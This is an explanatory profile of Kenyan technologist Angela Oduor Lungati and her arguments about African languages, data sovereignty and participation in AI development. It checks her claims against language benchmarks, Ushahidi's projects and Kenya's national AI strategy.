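# Angela Oduor Lungati on African participation, representation and inclusion in AI development

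## Angela Oduor Lungati, Ushahidi and the record of her statements on AI

Angela Oduor Lungati is a Kenyan technologist and the executive director of Ushahidi, a Nairobi nonprofit whose open-source software lets organisations collect reports from the public and put them on a map. Since 2024 she has argued in articles, talks and interviews that AI systems leave out African languages and experience, that Africans should build and govern these systems as well as use them, and that communities should have a say when others reuse their data.

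A few terms recur in that argument. AI systems learn from *training data*, such as text, speech or images. A *large language model* is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. It tends to do worse in a *low-resource language*, which has little digital text or recorded speech to train AI on, however many people speak it. Ushahidi works with *community-generated data*, the reports, messages and voice notes that people submit about their own circumstances. Lungati thinks such data could help make up for this shortage, but she also fears *data extractivism*, which means taking data from a community and profiting from it while giving little or nothing back. An *open licence* is a standard permission that lets anyone reuse a work or dataset, sometimes on conditions such as giving credit. She considers this too weak a protection, so she is interested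 in *data sovereignty*, the power of a people, community or state to decide how others hold and use data about it, and in a *data commons*, a pool of data that many contributors share under rules on who may use it and how. Those rules might include *benefit-sharing*, in which the people who supplied the data receive part of the value made from it.

### Career

Lungati's parents, both engineers, were in Odessa, then part of the Soviet Union, when she was born, according to Lungati and Green (2026) in *Data-centred technology and building AI for humanity*, an episode of an Oxford University podcast that Caroline Green presents. Lungati trained as a software developer but has not written code in years. In an earlier episode of the same podcast, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Connecting global conversations on ethical AI*, she recalls volunteering in her third year at university at the iHub,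 a technology hub then opening in Nairobi, where she met programmers who built tools for local problems. She and friends founded AkiraChix, a nonprofit that brings women into technology through school clubs, coding camps and a one-year course for women from low-income areas, whom it then helps find jobs.

The date she took charge of Ushahidi is uncertain by a year or two. In a March 2024 interview, she told the Open Knowledge Foundation (2024), a nonprofit that promotes open data, that she took over at the beginning of the COVID-19 crisis, which would be early 2020. Earlier in the interview, she spoke of her last five or six years as executive director, which points to 2018 or 2019.

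She also chairs the board of Creative Commons, the nonprofit that publishes the best-known open licences. According to Creative Commons' *Welcoming Angela Oduor Lungati as CC Board Chair* (2024), she joined the board in 2021 and became its first Kenyan chair on 30 October 2024, for a two-year term. That term has ended, but she appears to still be chair. Creative Commons' *Board Members* listed her as chair in August 2026, the World Economic Forum's profile *Angela Oduor Lungati* still did in November, and Creative Commons has announced no successor. She is also a fellow of the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, where she is working out terms on which Ushahidi could share community data with AI developers.

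### From text message to decision

*Ushahidi* is Swahili for "testimony". Violence broke out across Kenya when officials announced the results of the 2007 election, and a media blackout kept people in one part of the country from learning what was happening in another. Five Kenyan bloggers quickly put up a website. Anyone could report a riot, or a quiet neighbourhood, by text message, email or Twitter, and the site placed each report on a map. Lungati stressed to the Open Knowledge Foundation that information came up from residents instead of trickling down from official sources. The founders then released the code for others to use elsewhere. Kenyans have used it in every national election since.

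A project today starts when an organisation, such as a county government or a charity, sets up its own copy of the software, which Ushahidi calls a deployment. The organisation, known as the *deployer*, owns the data that comes in. It collects reports through channels its public already uses, mainly text messages, since almost any phone can send one, but also WhatsApp, a smartphone app or a web form. The software gathers the reports in one place, but each must be translated, categorised and located before they make a usable map. For most of Ushahidi's history, a crowd of volunteers did this work. The deployer can then act on the reports or pass them to others. In Tana River County in Kenya, where Ushahidi worked with the charity World Vision to collect residents' experience of climate change, reports could go to organisations able to respond or to the responsible authorities, as an Ushahidi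 speaker explained in GSMA's *CC Podcast Transcript* (2023).

No step in this chain requires an authority to act. Lungati acknowledged to the Open Knowledge Foundation that there is a gap between getting data and the point where it influences change.

The usual measure of Ushahidi's reach is over 200,000 deployments in about 160 countries, with more than 50 million reports. In her conversation with Green, Lungati described the 200,000 as counties or civil society organisations, but individuals also set up deployments, and one organisation can set up several. The total is also hard to reconcile with a Rights CoLab case study of Ushahidi, which put the deployments of 2020 at over 1,400, in what Lungati remembers as a year of soaring use. Reaching 200,000 since 2008 would take something like 13,000 a year. The 1,400 may cover only maps about the pandemic, or the larger total may include every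 trial sign-up. Either way, the total counts how often people started the software and does not show how many of those projects gathered reports that mattered.

### Frena la Curva

One of Lungati's favourite examples is Frena la Curva (roughly, "flatten the curve"), a project from Spain. It began as an online forum and soon added a map where people who could not leave home for food or medicine during the March 2020 lockdown could find others nearby who were willing to fetch it. The cooperative Kaleidos.net built the map with Ushahidi's software. Coloured pins marked a person's own need, a need reported through an intermediary, an offer of help or an available service. ESMARTCITY (2020) reported that by 7 April the project had spread to 11 countries and gathered around 8,000 requests and offers.

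Lungati made larger claims in the Nairobi podcast. She believed the organisers had distributed more than 20,000 masks and guided the Spanish government's response, and she said that by June 2020 there were 22 maps in 22 other Spanish-speaking countries.

Other sources support her figure of 22 countries besides Spain fairly well. In December 2020 LabGov, a group that studies the shared governance of cities, reported more than 20 countries and named 21, including Spain. *Cartographies of Negotiation* (Calvo and Treré, 2025), a study of the project by two media scholars, adds the Dominican Republic and Paraguay, which brings the total to 22 besides Spain. But five of these (Brazil, France, Germany, Poland and Portugal) are not Spanish-speaking, and there were fewer maps than countries. Several Central American countries shared one map, and the Brazilian group organised its aid through a forum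 because it could not find anyone to build a map reliably in Ushahidi. It is unclear whether the project had reached all the countries by June, since the available counts date from April and December.

Lungati's figure for masks is unconfirmed. LabGov repeats the project's own indicators, including more than 9,000 pins on the map and 900 registered initiatives, but gives no number for masks.

Her account also leaves out the government's role. She describes technologists and communities coming together, but the regional government of Aragon's open-government laboratory started the project, and the entry in the OECD's *Stop the curve* (2020) describes it as a hybrid of government and community. This makes the project a less pure example of grassroots action, but still a valid one.

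Calvo and Treré interviewed 15 organisers from 14 countries, who reported that women, racialised communities and poorer people were less likely to use the Frena la Curva maps. This suggests that free software on a common phone may still reach well-connected people first. Much of the data came from the activists themselves, who could then check it and keep sensitive details off the map. A Costa Rican organiser thought the region needed its own model, based on local needs, rather than one brought from Spain. The study did not measure how many people used the maps or got help through them, so it does not establish how well Frena la Curva worked.

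### Why surveys fail, and what Distant Voices does instead

Lungati has her own doubts about questionnaires. Ushahidi met people on the channels they already had, and she told Green that this worked for its first 17 or 18 years. More recently, communities have developed what she calls research fatigue, as they tire of field workers who repeatedly arrive with a fixed set of questions. She could not remember when she had last filled out a survey herself.

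The fatigue gets worse when people give their time and never learn where their answers went, who has them or what came of them. Lungati accepts that policy changes slowly, and proposes that organisers report back on the stages in between. They could tell residents how many of their neighbours raised the same problem, and what the organisers put to the local member of parliament, even if the member did nothing. Earlier versions of the platform could send text alerts about a chosen region, but this is less than the reporting she proposes. Her evidence for the fatigue is what communities and partner organisations have told Ushahidi. It is plausible, but she gives no figures.

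Distant Voices, Ushahidi's newer tool, drops the fixed questions. People phone in and leave a recording or send a WhatsApp voice note about whatever seems important to them. Lungati has in mind, among others, older people who cannot manage a text message. AI then translates each message, identifies the place it refers to and classifies its subject, all of which volunteers used to do. The results from many messages go into a dashboard, a PDF or a policy brief. Ushahidi had tried some of this before. Lungati's article *Here's why we need inclusive AI*, published by Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, describes models for translation, location and categorisation that Ushahidi launched with the company Dataminr and that helped it analyse millions of tweets during Kenya's protests against a finance bill in June 2024.

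Open voice notes let speakers, rather than whoever writes a questionnaire, decide what to talk about. But the results then depend on the software understanding the speakers, and Lungati herself complains that AI serves many African languages badly. A mistranslated note can end up in the wrong category without anyone noticing. Ushahidi says the tool keeps its findings traceable to the original voices, which at least makes it possible to check them.

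Two pilots on climate resilience tested the tool in 2025. In its end-of-year report, Ushahidi (2026) counted more than 9,500 submissions in Nigeria and over 103,000 "voices" in Siaya County, Kenya, which it says fed into the county's planning. It does not explain whether a voice is a person or a message. Ushahidi adds that participation rose, insights deepened and institutions engaged more, but its published summary gives no earlier level of participation, no comparison with a survey in the same places and no account of how the changes were measured. The counts show that many people will leave a message, but it remains untested whether more people did so than would have answered a questionnaire, or whether they were different people.

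### The record, 2024 to 2026

Much of Lungati's public speaking on AI followed her Rise25 award in 2024. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, gives the award each year to 25 people whose work it thinks will make AI more responsible and inclusive, with five winners in each of five categories. Lungati was one of the "Change Agents", the category for people who bring excluded communities into technology. Mozilla scheduled the ceremony for 13 August 2024 in Dublin, and The Star's *Philip Thigo, two other Kenyans honoured for contribution to AI development* (2024), a Kenyan news report, appeared four days later. Some sources give a different year, perhaps because of the 25 in the award's name. The biographical note on her Context article calls her a 2025 honouree, and All Tech Is Human's *Championing Open-Source Technology and Data Equity*, a report on a livestream with her, uses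 both 2024 and 2025.

Mozilla also chose her as the keynote speaker of MozFest House Zambia, a festival in Lusaka. She was to speak on 20 November 2024 under the title "Your Data, Your Power" and then talk with Koliwe Majama, a Mozilla programme officer. Mozilla planned a livestream, but only the announcements are available, and they describe the talk slightly differently. Majama (2024) expected her to explore the usefulness of AI for Africa's communities, while the Mozilla Foundation's *Explore the Schedule for MozFest House Zambia* emphasised communities taking charge of their data. Both descriptions are in Mozilla's words and are not evidence of what Lungati said.

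Two of Lungati's own texts are undated. The Context article mentions the adoption of the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states agreed in September 2024, and places the finance bill in "this year", so it dates from the last months of 2024. Her Oxford essay, *Angela Oduor Lungati on rethinking openness in the age of AI*, looks back on the 2025 Nairobi event, and Green called the essay recent in April 2026. It also mentions 19 years of work at Ushahidi, the same figure Lungati gave that April, whereas she had said 17 in Nairobi. The essay most likely dates from early 2026.

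The sources also differ in how closely they preserve her words. The transcript of the Nairobi conversation is full of mishearings ("A Care Chicks" for AkiraChix), so its exact phrasing is less reliable than that of her essays. The settings were also friendly, and no host in the three interviews with transcripts asked her to support a figure.

| Date | Occasion | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2024, published 25 March | Online interview with the Open Knowledge Foundation | Text of the conversation |
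| Late 2024 | Article for Context by Lungati | Her own text |
| 20 November 2024 | Keynote at MozFest House Zambia, Lusaka | Announcements only |
| 12 December 2024 | Livestream with All Tech Is Human | Host's summary, with one long quotation; host also points to a recording |
| Second half of 2025, published 25 February 2026 | Nairobi podcast of the Institute for Ethics in AI, with the researcher Joy Buolamwini | Error-prone transcript |
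| Probably early 2026 | Oxford essay by Lungati | Her own text |
| April 2026, transcript August 2026 | Oxford podcast, Lungati and Green | Transcript |

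## Her 2024 article on African languages and data missing from AI systems

In her late 2024 article for Context, Lungati argues that missing data leads to harm. Developers train AI systems on little data from the global south and concentrate on well-resourced languages such as English, so their systems misinterpret African settings. Africans still depend on these systems, even though they work badly in Africa, because the continent has too few specialists and too little computing power to build its own. The resulting harm falls mainly on people who are already excluded.

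She gives no example of a tool that failed or a person it harmed. Her Kenyan examples instead show AI being useful. Programmers had used generative AI to explain the finance bill to the public, and one built a GPT tool on the auditor general's reports to expose corruption. But those reports are in English, so they are a poor test of what a model can do in a Kenyan language.

### How scarce data makes a model worse

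A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text and adjusting itself when the prediction is wrong. A common English word appears millions of times in its training data, in many contexts. In a language with few documents, the same word may appear a handful of times or never, leaving the model little or no evidence of its meaning and grammar. The model can use what it has learned from related languages, but this causes other errors. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for Ugandan languages that sometimes replied in Acholi to people who wrote in Dopadhola, a related language with less training data.

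African languages are scarce in FineWeb2, a large public collection of web text in languages other than English. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, found that they make up less than 0.5% of its more than four billion documents, against 13.3% for Russian. They also found that OpenAI's GPT-4o mostly did better in the African languages with more text. The rank correlation between amount of text and performance was 0.85 for identifying a text's topic and 0.64 for translation, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The comparison covered only 14 languages, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

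The Ugandan work is better evidence that data is the cause. Akera and colleagues at Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, further trained Qwen 3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 750 million characters of text. Much of this text was not online, including out-of-print books they scanned and over 500 hours of local radio talk shows they transcribed. They scored translations in 31 Ugandan languages by how closely the characters matched a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.19 for the original model to 0.40 for theirs. The model was no larger, so the gain came from the new data and training, although some of the gain may reflect practice at translating.

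### Counting languages and counting speakers

Lungati writes that Africa has about 2,000 languages, 75 of which have more than a million speakers each. If developers covered all 75, they would still leave out about 1,925 languages, or 96%, but a much smaller share of people. If the smaller languages averaged 100,000 speakers, a figure used only for illustration, together they would have about 190 million speakers, or roughly 13% of Africa's 1.5 billion people. Many of those people also speak a larger language.

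Coverage has not reached 75 languages either. The survey *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (2025) found public datasets for 42. Azime and colleagues counted 57 in FLORES-200, a common test set for translation. So the shortage also affects languages with millions of speakers.

### Africa's share of data and research

In her 2026 podcast with Green, Lungati estimated that African datasets make up slightly above 10% of AI training data, "maybe even less than that". She named no source, and other published figures are much lower. Germany's development agency, GIZ, put the share at 2% in *Africa-relevant open datasets* (2025), using a number from earlier work. The share in FineWeb2 is lower still. Even on Wikipedia, Azime and colleagues found that 53 African languages together account for less than 5% of articles.

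These figures measure different things. An English news story from Nairobi counts as data from Africa but not as data in an African language. Leading AI companies do not publish a full list of their training data, so outsiders cannot work out the true share. Still, 10% is probably too high, and a lower number would strengthen her argument.

In her Oxford essay, Lungati also writes that Africa has about 18% of the world's population but produces less than 1% of global AI research. The population share is right, but she attributes the research share only to unnamed "recent assessments", and it remains unconfirmed. Any such figure depends on how one assigns papers to places. Azime and colleagues, for example, belong to the African research community Masakhane, but three of the four also work at universities in Germany or Canada. A lack of research papers also doesn't show a lack of training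 data, though Lungati moves straight from one to the other.

### Swahili and Luo

Lungati was more specific in the podcast, where she said that Claude and ChatGPT will speak Swahili but doubted that they cover Luo "really well". Luo, also called Dholuo, is her family's language and has several million speakers, mostly in western Kenya. Most residents of Siaya County, where Ushahidi piloted Distant Voices, speak it, so Ushahidi's own tool needs to work in Luo.

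The evidence supports her doubt, but mostly indirectly. Azime and colleagues sorted African languages into four tiers of readiness for AI safety testing, with Swahili in the first and Luo in the third. They considered the amount of web text, translation scores from Google's Gemini, the number of speakers and whether a country where the language is spoken has a national AI policy. A policy does not help a chatbot understand Luo, so the tiers are only a rough guide to performance. The gap predates ChatGPT. According to the 2025 survey, three widely used earlier multilingual models (mBERT, mT5 and XLM-R) all covered Swahili, but none covered Luo.

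Acholi, a close relative of Luo, provides a more direct example. Akera and colleagues asked ChatGPT in Acholi how to apply for a passport in Uganda. It recognised the language but misread the question as one about distance, and asked which town the user meant. Their own model listed the steps. This was a single question from 2025, in a paper that promotes their model.

AI models still make mistakes even in Swahili. Kenya's AI safety institute, which contributed the Swahili results to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), reported that models misread prompts and gave many answers that mixed Swahili with English.

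Developers are now building speech tools for Luo. Microsoft Research's *Paza* presents speech recognition models for six Kenyan languages, including Luo, and reports that additional training improved transcription in all six. It tested early versions with farmers, but only in Kikuyu and Swahili. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) adapts another speech model to Luo, Kikuyu and Kalenjin. It reports progress on the project's own recordings but does not claim to lead on public benchmarks.

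### Benchmarks across several languages

Lungati's general claim was correct when she made it. *IrokoBench*, a set of tests that people translated into 17 African languages, had found that GPT-4o and other models of the time performed much worse in these languages than in English or French.

A later benchmark, AfroBench, covers 64 African languages, according to Shikwambane's *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (2026). Azime and colleagues report scores on its lighter version, which covers 14 African languages but not Luo. The lighter version's seven tasks include translation, mathematics and reading comprehension.

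| Model | Average in English | Average in African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 39.6 |

The report dates from October 2026, but these models are much older, and newer ones have overtaken them. The Sahara leaderboard accompanies *Where Are We?* (2025). On it, UBC NLP, a research group at the University of British Columbia, lists an average of 36.0 for GPT-4.1 and 50.0 for GPT-5, which was released a few months later. Gemini 3 Pro leads with 55.7. Progress was uneven, however. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both scored 11.1 in the weakest of the four areas that make up the average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower overall than the older Claude Sonnet 4.

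More recent models do very well on knowledge questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% on a multiple-choice test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. That is strong evidence that the gap has narrowed for some large African languages. But one language could still score much lower than the rest. The average would also be 94% if 41 languages scored 95% and one scored 53%. Anthropic gives no result for Luo and acknowledges that Claude's output quality varies by language.

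Other tasks remain harder. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested whether models recognise harmful content in ten African languages. The strongest models kept much of their English performance when they only had to decide whether a text was harmful. When they had to identify the type of harm, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 54% on a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Part of the difficulty is the task itself, but nearly all models did better on English translations of the same texts. Poor language coverage could plausibly lead to real harm through weak safety filters. That link between coverage and harm is the step in Lungati's argument with the least evidence, and these tests measure errors without showing who suffers from them.

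Lungati's complaint also goes beyond fluency, since a model can be fluent in a language and still get the local culture wrong. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) tested this with questions about African culture. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 2.4 points lower in African languages than in English. Open models did considerably worse on African culture than on general knowledge, even in English. This supports Lungati's view that AI systems lack data about African life as well as African languages.

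### Will larger models close the gap anyway?

Someone could accept all this and still think no special effort is necessary, because AI companies will close the gap as they build larger multilingual models. The rising scores are the best argument for this. Models also learn languages their makers may not have targeted. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 did not list Akan, a Ghanaian language, as one it supported, yet it correctly translated an Akan sentence about a child's first day of school.

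One simple sentence is an easy test, and a broader test in Ghana had less encouraging results. In *Nsanku*, Moore, Owusu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models Bible verses in 43 Ghanaian languages, each paired with English. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 26.9 out of 100, and no model was both strong and consistent across languages. The scores measure closeness to one particular translation, so they understate the quality of good paraphrases. But the models may have seen these Bible texts in training, which would inflate their scores.

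The Ugandan model shows that targeted work can improve translation, as it translated better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and the other large models in the comparison in 24 of 31 languages. But on general knowledge in three African languages, it scored 41.7%, well behind GPT-4o's 64.8%. Part of its success also came from Qwen 3, the large company's model it was built on. Local data and larger models seem to complement each other.

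The case for special effort is stronger in speech. WaxalNet, a 2026 benchmark of 19 African languages, compared small models given extra training in these languages with large general models without it. The small models got 38.0% of words wrong on average, compared with 64.9% for the best general model. The amount of data needed may also be manageable, since Microsoft found in its Paza project that accuracy levels off after about 150 to 300 hours of labelled recordings.

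*Towards Model as a Library* (2026) concludes that scale alone cannot fix the data gap. That looks too pessimistic for text in the larger African languages, although outsiders cannot tell how much of the recent progress came from scale and how much from African data that companies deliberately added. For speech, and for languages with little text online, the evidence favours collecting more data. The need for speech data matters for Ushahidi, which now relies on voice notes.

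### Masakhane, GhanaNLP and Lelapa AI

Lungati's article praises three African groups for creating datasets in low-resource languages and using them in AI. Masakhane, a grassroots group, has coordinated the creation of translation data in many African languages, and *Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum* (2026) credits it with benchmarks across 20 languages for recognising names and parts of speech. Software needs to recognise names to find a place mentioned in a message and map the report.

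GhanaNLP produced the Nsanku benchmark, which covers 43 languages. Forty-two of them had never appeared in a major translation benchmark, so developers had no common way to tell whether their models worked in those languages. Members of the group also helped build a collection of 25,421 sentence pairs in English and Akuapem Twi, a variety of Akan.

Lelapa AI, a South African company, helped develop AfroBench and makes small models that need little computing power. Its InkubaLM covers Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, isiZulu and isiXhosa with 0.4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The larger Ugandan model has 32 billion. A small model can be useful for narrow tasks, but it does not replace a large one. InkubaLM has done respectably at translation and at judging whether a text is positive or negative. But when Akera and colleagues gave it general knowledge questions in Swahili,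 it got 25.4% right, about the same as guessing among four options, while GPT-4o got 77.4%.

### The Malawi Voice Data Commons

Ushahidi and Mozilla are partners in the Malawi Voice Data Commons, a project that collects speech in the Malawian languages Chichewa, Chitumbuka and Chiyao. Marine Collins Ragnet and Katerina Siira, researchers at New York University, lead the project, and the UN Development Programme and Malawian universities also take part. It is meant to let rural residents call a toll-free number from a basic phone and report a flood or an outbreak of violence in their own language.

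Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* (2026) describes a system in which a local server detects urgent keywords in calls and flags those calls for responders. More powerful computers in New York later produce a better transcript. The team is adapting Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, with new recordings in Chichewa, and the collected speech can also be used to train other systems. Communities keep ownership of their recordings and can ask for them to be deleted, a safeguard against the exploitation that Lungati fears.

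Portulans, a research institute where Collins Ragnet is a senior fellow, also writes that the project reduces emergency response times from 72 hours to 6, but does not explain who measured this or how. NYU Steinhardt's *Data Commons* describes a system the team will build, with a $100,000 award to pay for a pilot, so the 6 hours are probably a target. Neither account gives the number of recordings, the accuracy of the transcripts or an example of an emergency the system handled. Portulans expects Malawian institutions to run the system by 2027.

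Chichewa is a practical choice for the first recordings because it is Malawi's most widely spoken language. But Azime and colleagues, who list it as Nyanja, already place it in their top tier, with Chitumbuka in the second. Chiyao belongs in the lowest tier because it is not in FLORES-200, so recordings in Chiyao would probably do more to fill the gap that Lungati describes.

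## Her 2025 Nairobi conversation on who builds and governs AI

In October 2025 Lungati moderated a panel in Nairobi after a screening of *Coded Bias*, a documentary about Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who found that face recognition software often fails on dark skin. Ushahidi was one of the hosts. *Nairobi to host AI documentary screening as ethics debate intensifies* (Labanya, 2025) gave the date as 11 October. Green recorded her podcast with the two women the same day, and asked whether Africa is still receiving AI rather than building it.

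According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's transcript, Lungati thought that people who build AI still see Africans mainly as consumers, and that local work is at an early stage. But she said more Africans now believe they must build the tools themselves if the tools are to improve their lives. She said they need computing power, training data, enough people on the continent who can build AI systems, and helpful government policy, which she called the most important.

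Buolamwini added that Africans already help make AI. Kenyan content moderators, for example, sort through traumatic material for low pay. On this view, Africa's problem is more a lack of ownership and decision-making power than a lack of participation in building AI.

### Computing power and staff

AI companies usually charge for the amount of text a model reads and writes, so a nonprofit's bill grows with every message it processes. In her 2024 article, Lungati wrote that using models at scale is relatively expensive, especially for nonprofits, and that building one also takes heavy investment in computing. She gave no prices, but at an illustrative one US cent per message, Ushahidi would pay about $1,000 to process the 103,000 submissions from Siaya and $250,000 to process 25 million tweets. All Tech Is Human reported that in her livestream that December, she mentioned alternative language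 models as a possible way to lower the barrier.

Vota (2026) reports in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity and about 18% of its people. Its capacity per person is therefore less than an eighteenth of the world average. Data centres also support banks and websites, so this is only a rough guide to AI computing. Vota also cites an estimate from Lelapa AI that the United States and China operate more than 90% of the computing power usable for AI. Both figures are second-hand, but they support Lungati's point about scarcity.

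Good counts of Africa's AI specialists are harder to find. *The State of AI in Africa Report* (2025), from the Nairobi research centre CIPIT, describes critical skill shortages in many regions and says Rwanda struggles to keep its AI talent.

In March 2024, Lungati had complained to the Open Knowledge Foundation that large technology companies were "taking all the talent". She did not blame staff who left, since they had families to feed. Some Kenyan developers planned to earn good money for a while and then return to nonprofits, but she was still waiting for them to come back.

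She was describing what she saw in her own field and gave no numbers. This is also a different problem from the one she raised in Nairobi. An engineer who leaves a charity for a foreign company's Nairobi office still lives in Kenya and may learn skills the charity could not teach, so Kenya may not lose from the move even though the charity does.

### Kenya's national AI strategy

Lungati was "really pleased" with the strategy that Kenya launched in March 2025. She praised the cooperation between industry, academia and policymakers behind it, and expected other African countries to follow Kenya. She also said she knew the authors, who had spent years "in the trenches with us", so she was praising the work of allies. She did not single out any measure in the strategy.

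The strategy's three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. These correspond closely to her own conditions, with training for specialists as a supporting measure. *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (Williams, 2026) lists more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027, local data centres, computing platforms and datasets for training local models, and apprenticeships. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, which supported the drafting, notes that the European Union and Germany helped pay for it. The strategy aims for greater self-sufficiency but still needed foreign money, which does not make it less Kenyan.

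The strategy will cost 152 billion shillings (about $1.18 billion) to carry out, and The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reports that the government has not fully worked out how to pay for it. The law blog Inside Privacy notes that the strategy is not legally binding.

Progress on the strategy has so far mostly been in planning. The government released an implementation roadmap on 31 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap*. In July 2026 it asked the public to comment on a draft AI policy, according to allAfrica's *Govt Opens Public Participation On Kenya's AI Policy* (2026). The fibre network has reached all 47 counties, but that programme began long before the AI strategy. The country's best-known AI data-centre project, a $1 billion geothermal plan by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, dates from 2024, also before the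 strategy.

Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that a Senate committee rejected a separate AI bill over fears that harsh penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee wants legislation to wait for the national policy.

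This dispute shows a gap in Lungati's fourth condition, since a "conducive" policy environment could mean light rules that let small developers experiment or strict ones that protect the people whose data they use. The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) identifies a lack of responsive regulation as a barrier to AI in Kenya, whereas the senators worried about too much regulation. Lungati wants both local innovation and protection for communities, but in Nairobi she did not say which should take priority when they conflict.

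### Africa as a bloc

Lungati also worried that African governments were each making their own plans while the European Union and the United States acted as blocs. She wanted the African Union to set out what would be good for the continent, so that each country could draw on it for its national strategy. She argued that African countries would have real influence together, but did not say what they should ask for.

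Much of what she describes already appears in policy documents. The AU published a continental AI strategy in July 2024, which calls for investment in infrastructure, shared datasets, skills and ethical governance. It also calls for the AU's Commission to prepare a five-year implementation plan and for member states to adopt the guidance nationally. Williams found the same priorities in the plans of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, while South Africa still had only a policy framework. Rwanda adopted its policy in 2022, two years before the continental strategy, so the AU cannot take credit for all of this.

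Her comparison with other blocs also has limits. The United States is a single country, and the EU can pass laws that bind its members, such as its AI Act, while the AU can only urge its members to follow its AI strategy. CIPIT names enforcement and regional coordination as central concerns. Some states, particularly in Central Africa, lack the infrastructure and institutions to take much part.

African governments are also competing with each other. Kenya says it wants to be the regional leader in AI research and its commercial use. Rwanda is studying whether to build a very large data centre to serve the continent and attract regional investment. One shared centre might well be cheaper than several national ones, but most governments would then be paying for computing power in another country. This is probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of AU leadership.

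### The "irrational path"

In the same conversation, Buolamwini warned that data centres compete with residents for electricity and water and need few workers after construction. Lungati agreed. She said the "rational" path would be to copy what richer countries have done, starting with a big data centre. She preferred what she calls the "irrational path", where developers would learn from how communities already do things and find methods that use less energy.

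The idea is appealing but vague, as she named no method or energy saving. Small models are an obvious candidate, although they contain much less knowledge than large ones. Her idea also fits poorly with her praise for Kenya's strategy, which includes new data centres. The government wants them to be green, but this is still closer to the usual approach with cleaner power than to a different approach.

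Vota, who writes about technology and development, argues for adapting existing models first. He starts with an event in June 2026, when a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model three days after its release, and the company switched it off worldwide. African clinics or ministries that rely on such a service can lose it overnight because of a decision in Washington.

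Yet he considers it unrealistic for African countries to train their own frontier models this decade, and he thinks national computing clusters mostly help the chip maker Nvidia. Instead, developers could download a small open model, train it further on local data and run it on phones people already own. No foreign government could then switch it off. Africans would control the parts that most affect a tool's usefulness, such as the data, the languages and the testing, which cost far less than training a large model from scratch.

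This argument is strong, and the Ugandan translation model built on Alibaba's Qwen 3 shows that the approach can work. Still, developers who build this way depend partly on a foreign company. The company cannot take back a downloaded model, but it can stop publishing new ones, and the old model will gradually fall behind. Developers also inherit any gaps in the original training.

Vota's plan is compatible with most of what Lungati wants, since both she and Vota are wary of copying large data centres. Lungati told Green that Ushahidi hoped to build its own models to avoid relying on ones made elsewhere without its communities' experience. Adapting a foreign model with that experience may be the most affordable way to do this.

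### Lungati's view of AI companies

Lungati's main worry about AI companies is that so few people get to build the technology. In her 2026 conversation with Green, she argued that this concentration of power affects how people use AI and even how they think and behave. But in Nairobi she said, "with a lot of caution", that some large companies had begun to recognise groups such as Masakhane and Lelapa AI and to put more resources into their work without pushing an agenda. She wanted to see how it turned out.

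By 2026 she sounded more conciliatory. Green wondered whether portraying technology executives as selfish makes it harder to bring everyone into the same room. Lungati found this difficult because she sometimes tries to hold AI systems to account, but she recalled advice from a leadership programme: "don't fight the person, fight the issue". She explained that people who feel attacked become defensive.

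This is sensible advice for a negotiation, but it has limits when the issue is concentrated power, because critics have to name the companies that hold that power and examine what they do. They can still avoid guessing at the motives of the people who work there, which may be all Lungati meant.

She also rejects the claim that ethics and safety work slows progress. In All Tech Is Human's summary of the 2024 livestream, she replied that developers innovate better when they focus on the good a technology should do, and asked whom it serves. Her reply redefines progress, but it does not show that ethical checks take no extra time. For example, she explained in Dataminr's *Using AI to Protect Human Rights* (2024) that someone reviews each report before it appears on Ushahidi's map. This review makes the map more trustworthy but delays urgent reports.

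### Dataminr and Kenya's 2024 protests

Ushahidi's partnership with Dataminr is a practical test of these views. Dataminr is a US company that scans social media and other public sources and alerts its customers to breaking events. In November 2023 it chose Ushahidi for a programme in which its AI scientists provide nonprofits with the expertise that Lungati says they struggle to afford.

Ushahidi needed the help. Its volunteers categorised only 14,169 of the about 100,000 reports it received around Kenya's 2022 election, according to *Uchaguzi-2022* (Mondini, Kotonya and colleagues, 2024), a paper that Lungati co-wrote with staff of both organisations. Lungati said in a Dataminr case study (2024) that work that had taken a hundred volunteers a couple of days now took a couple of hours with the partners' models for sorting, locating and translating messages.

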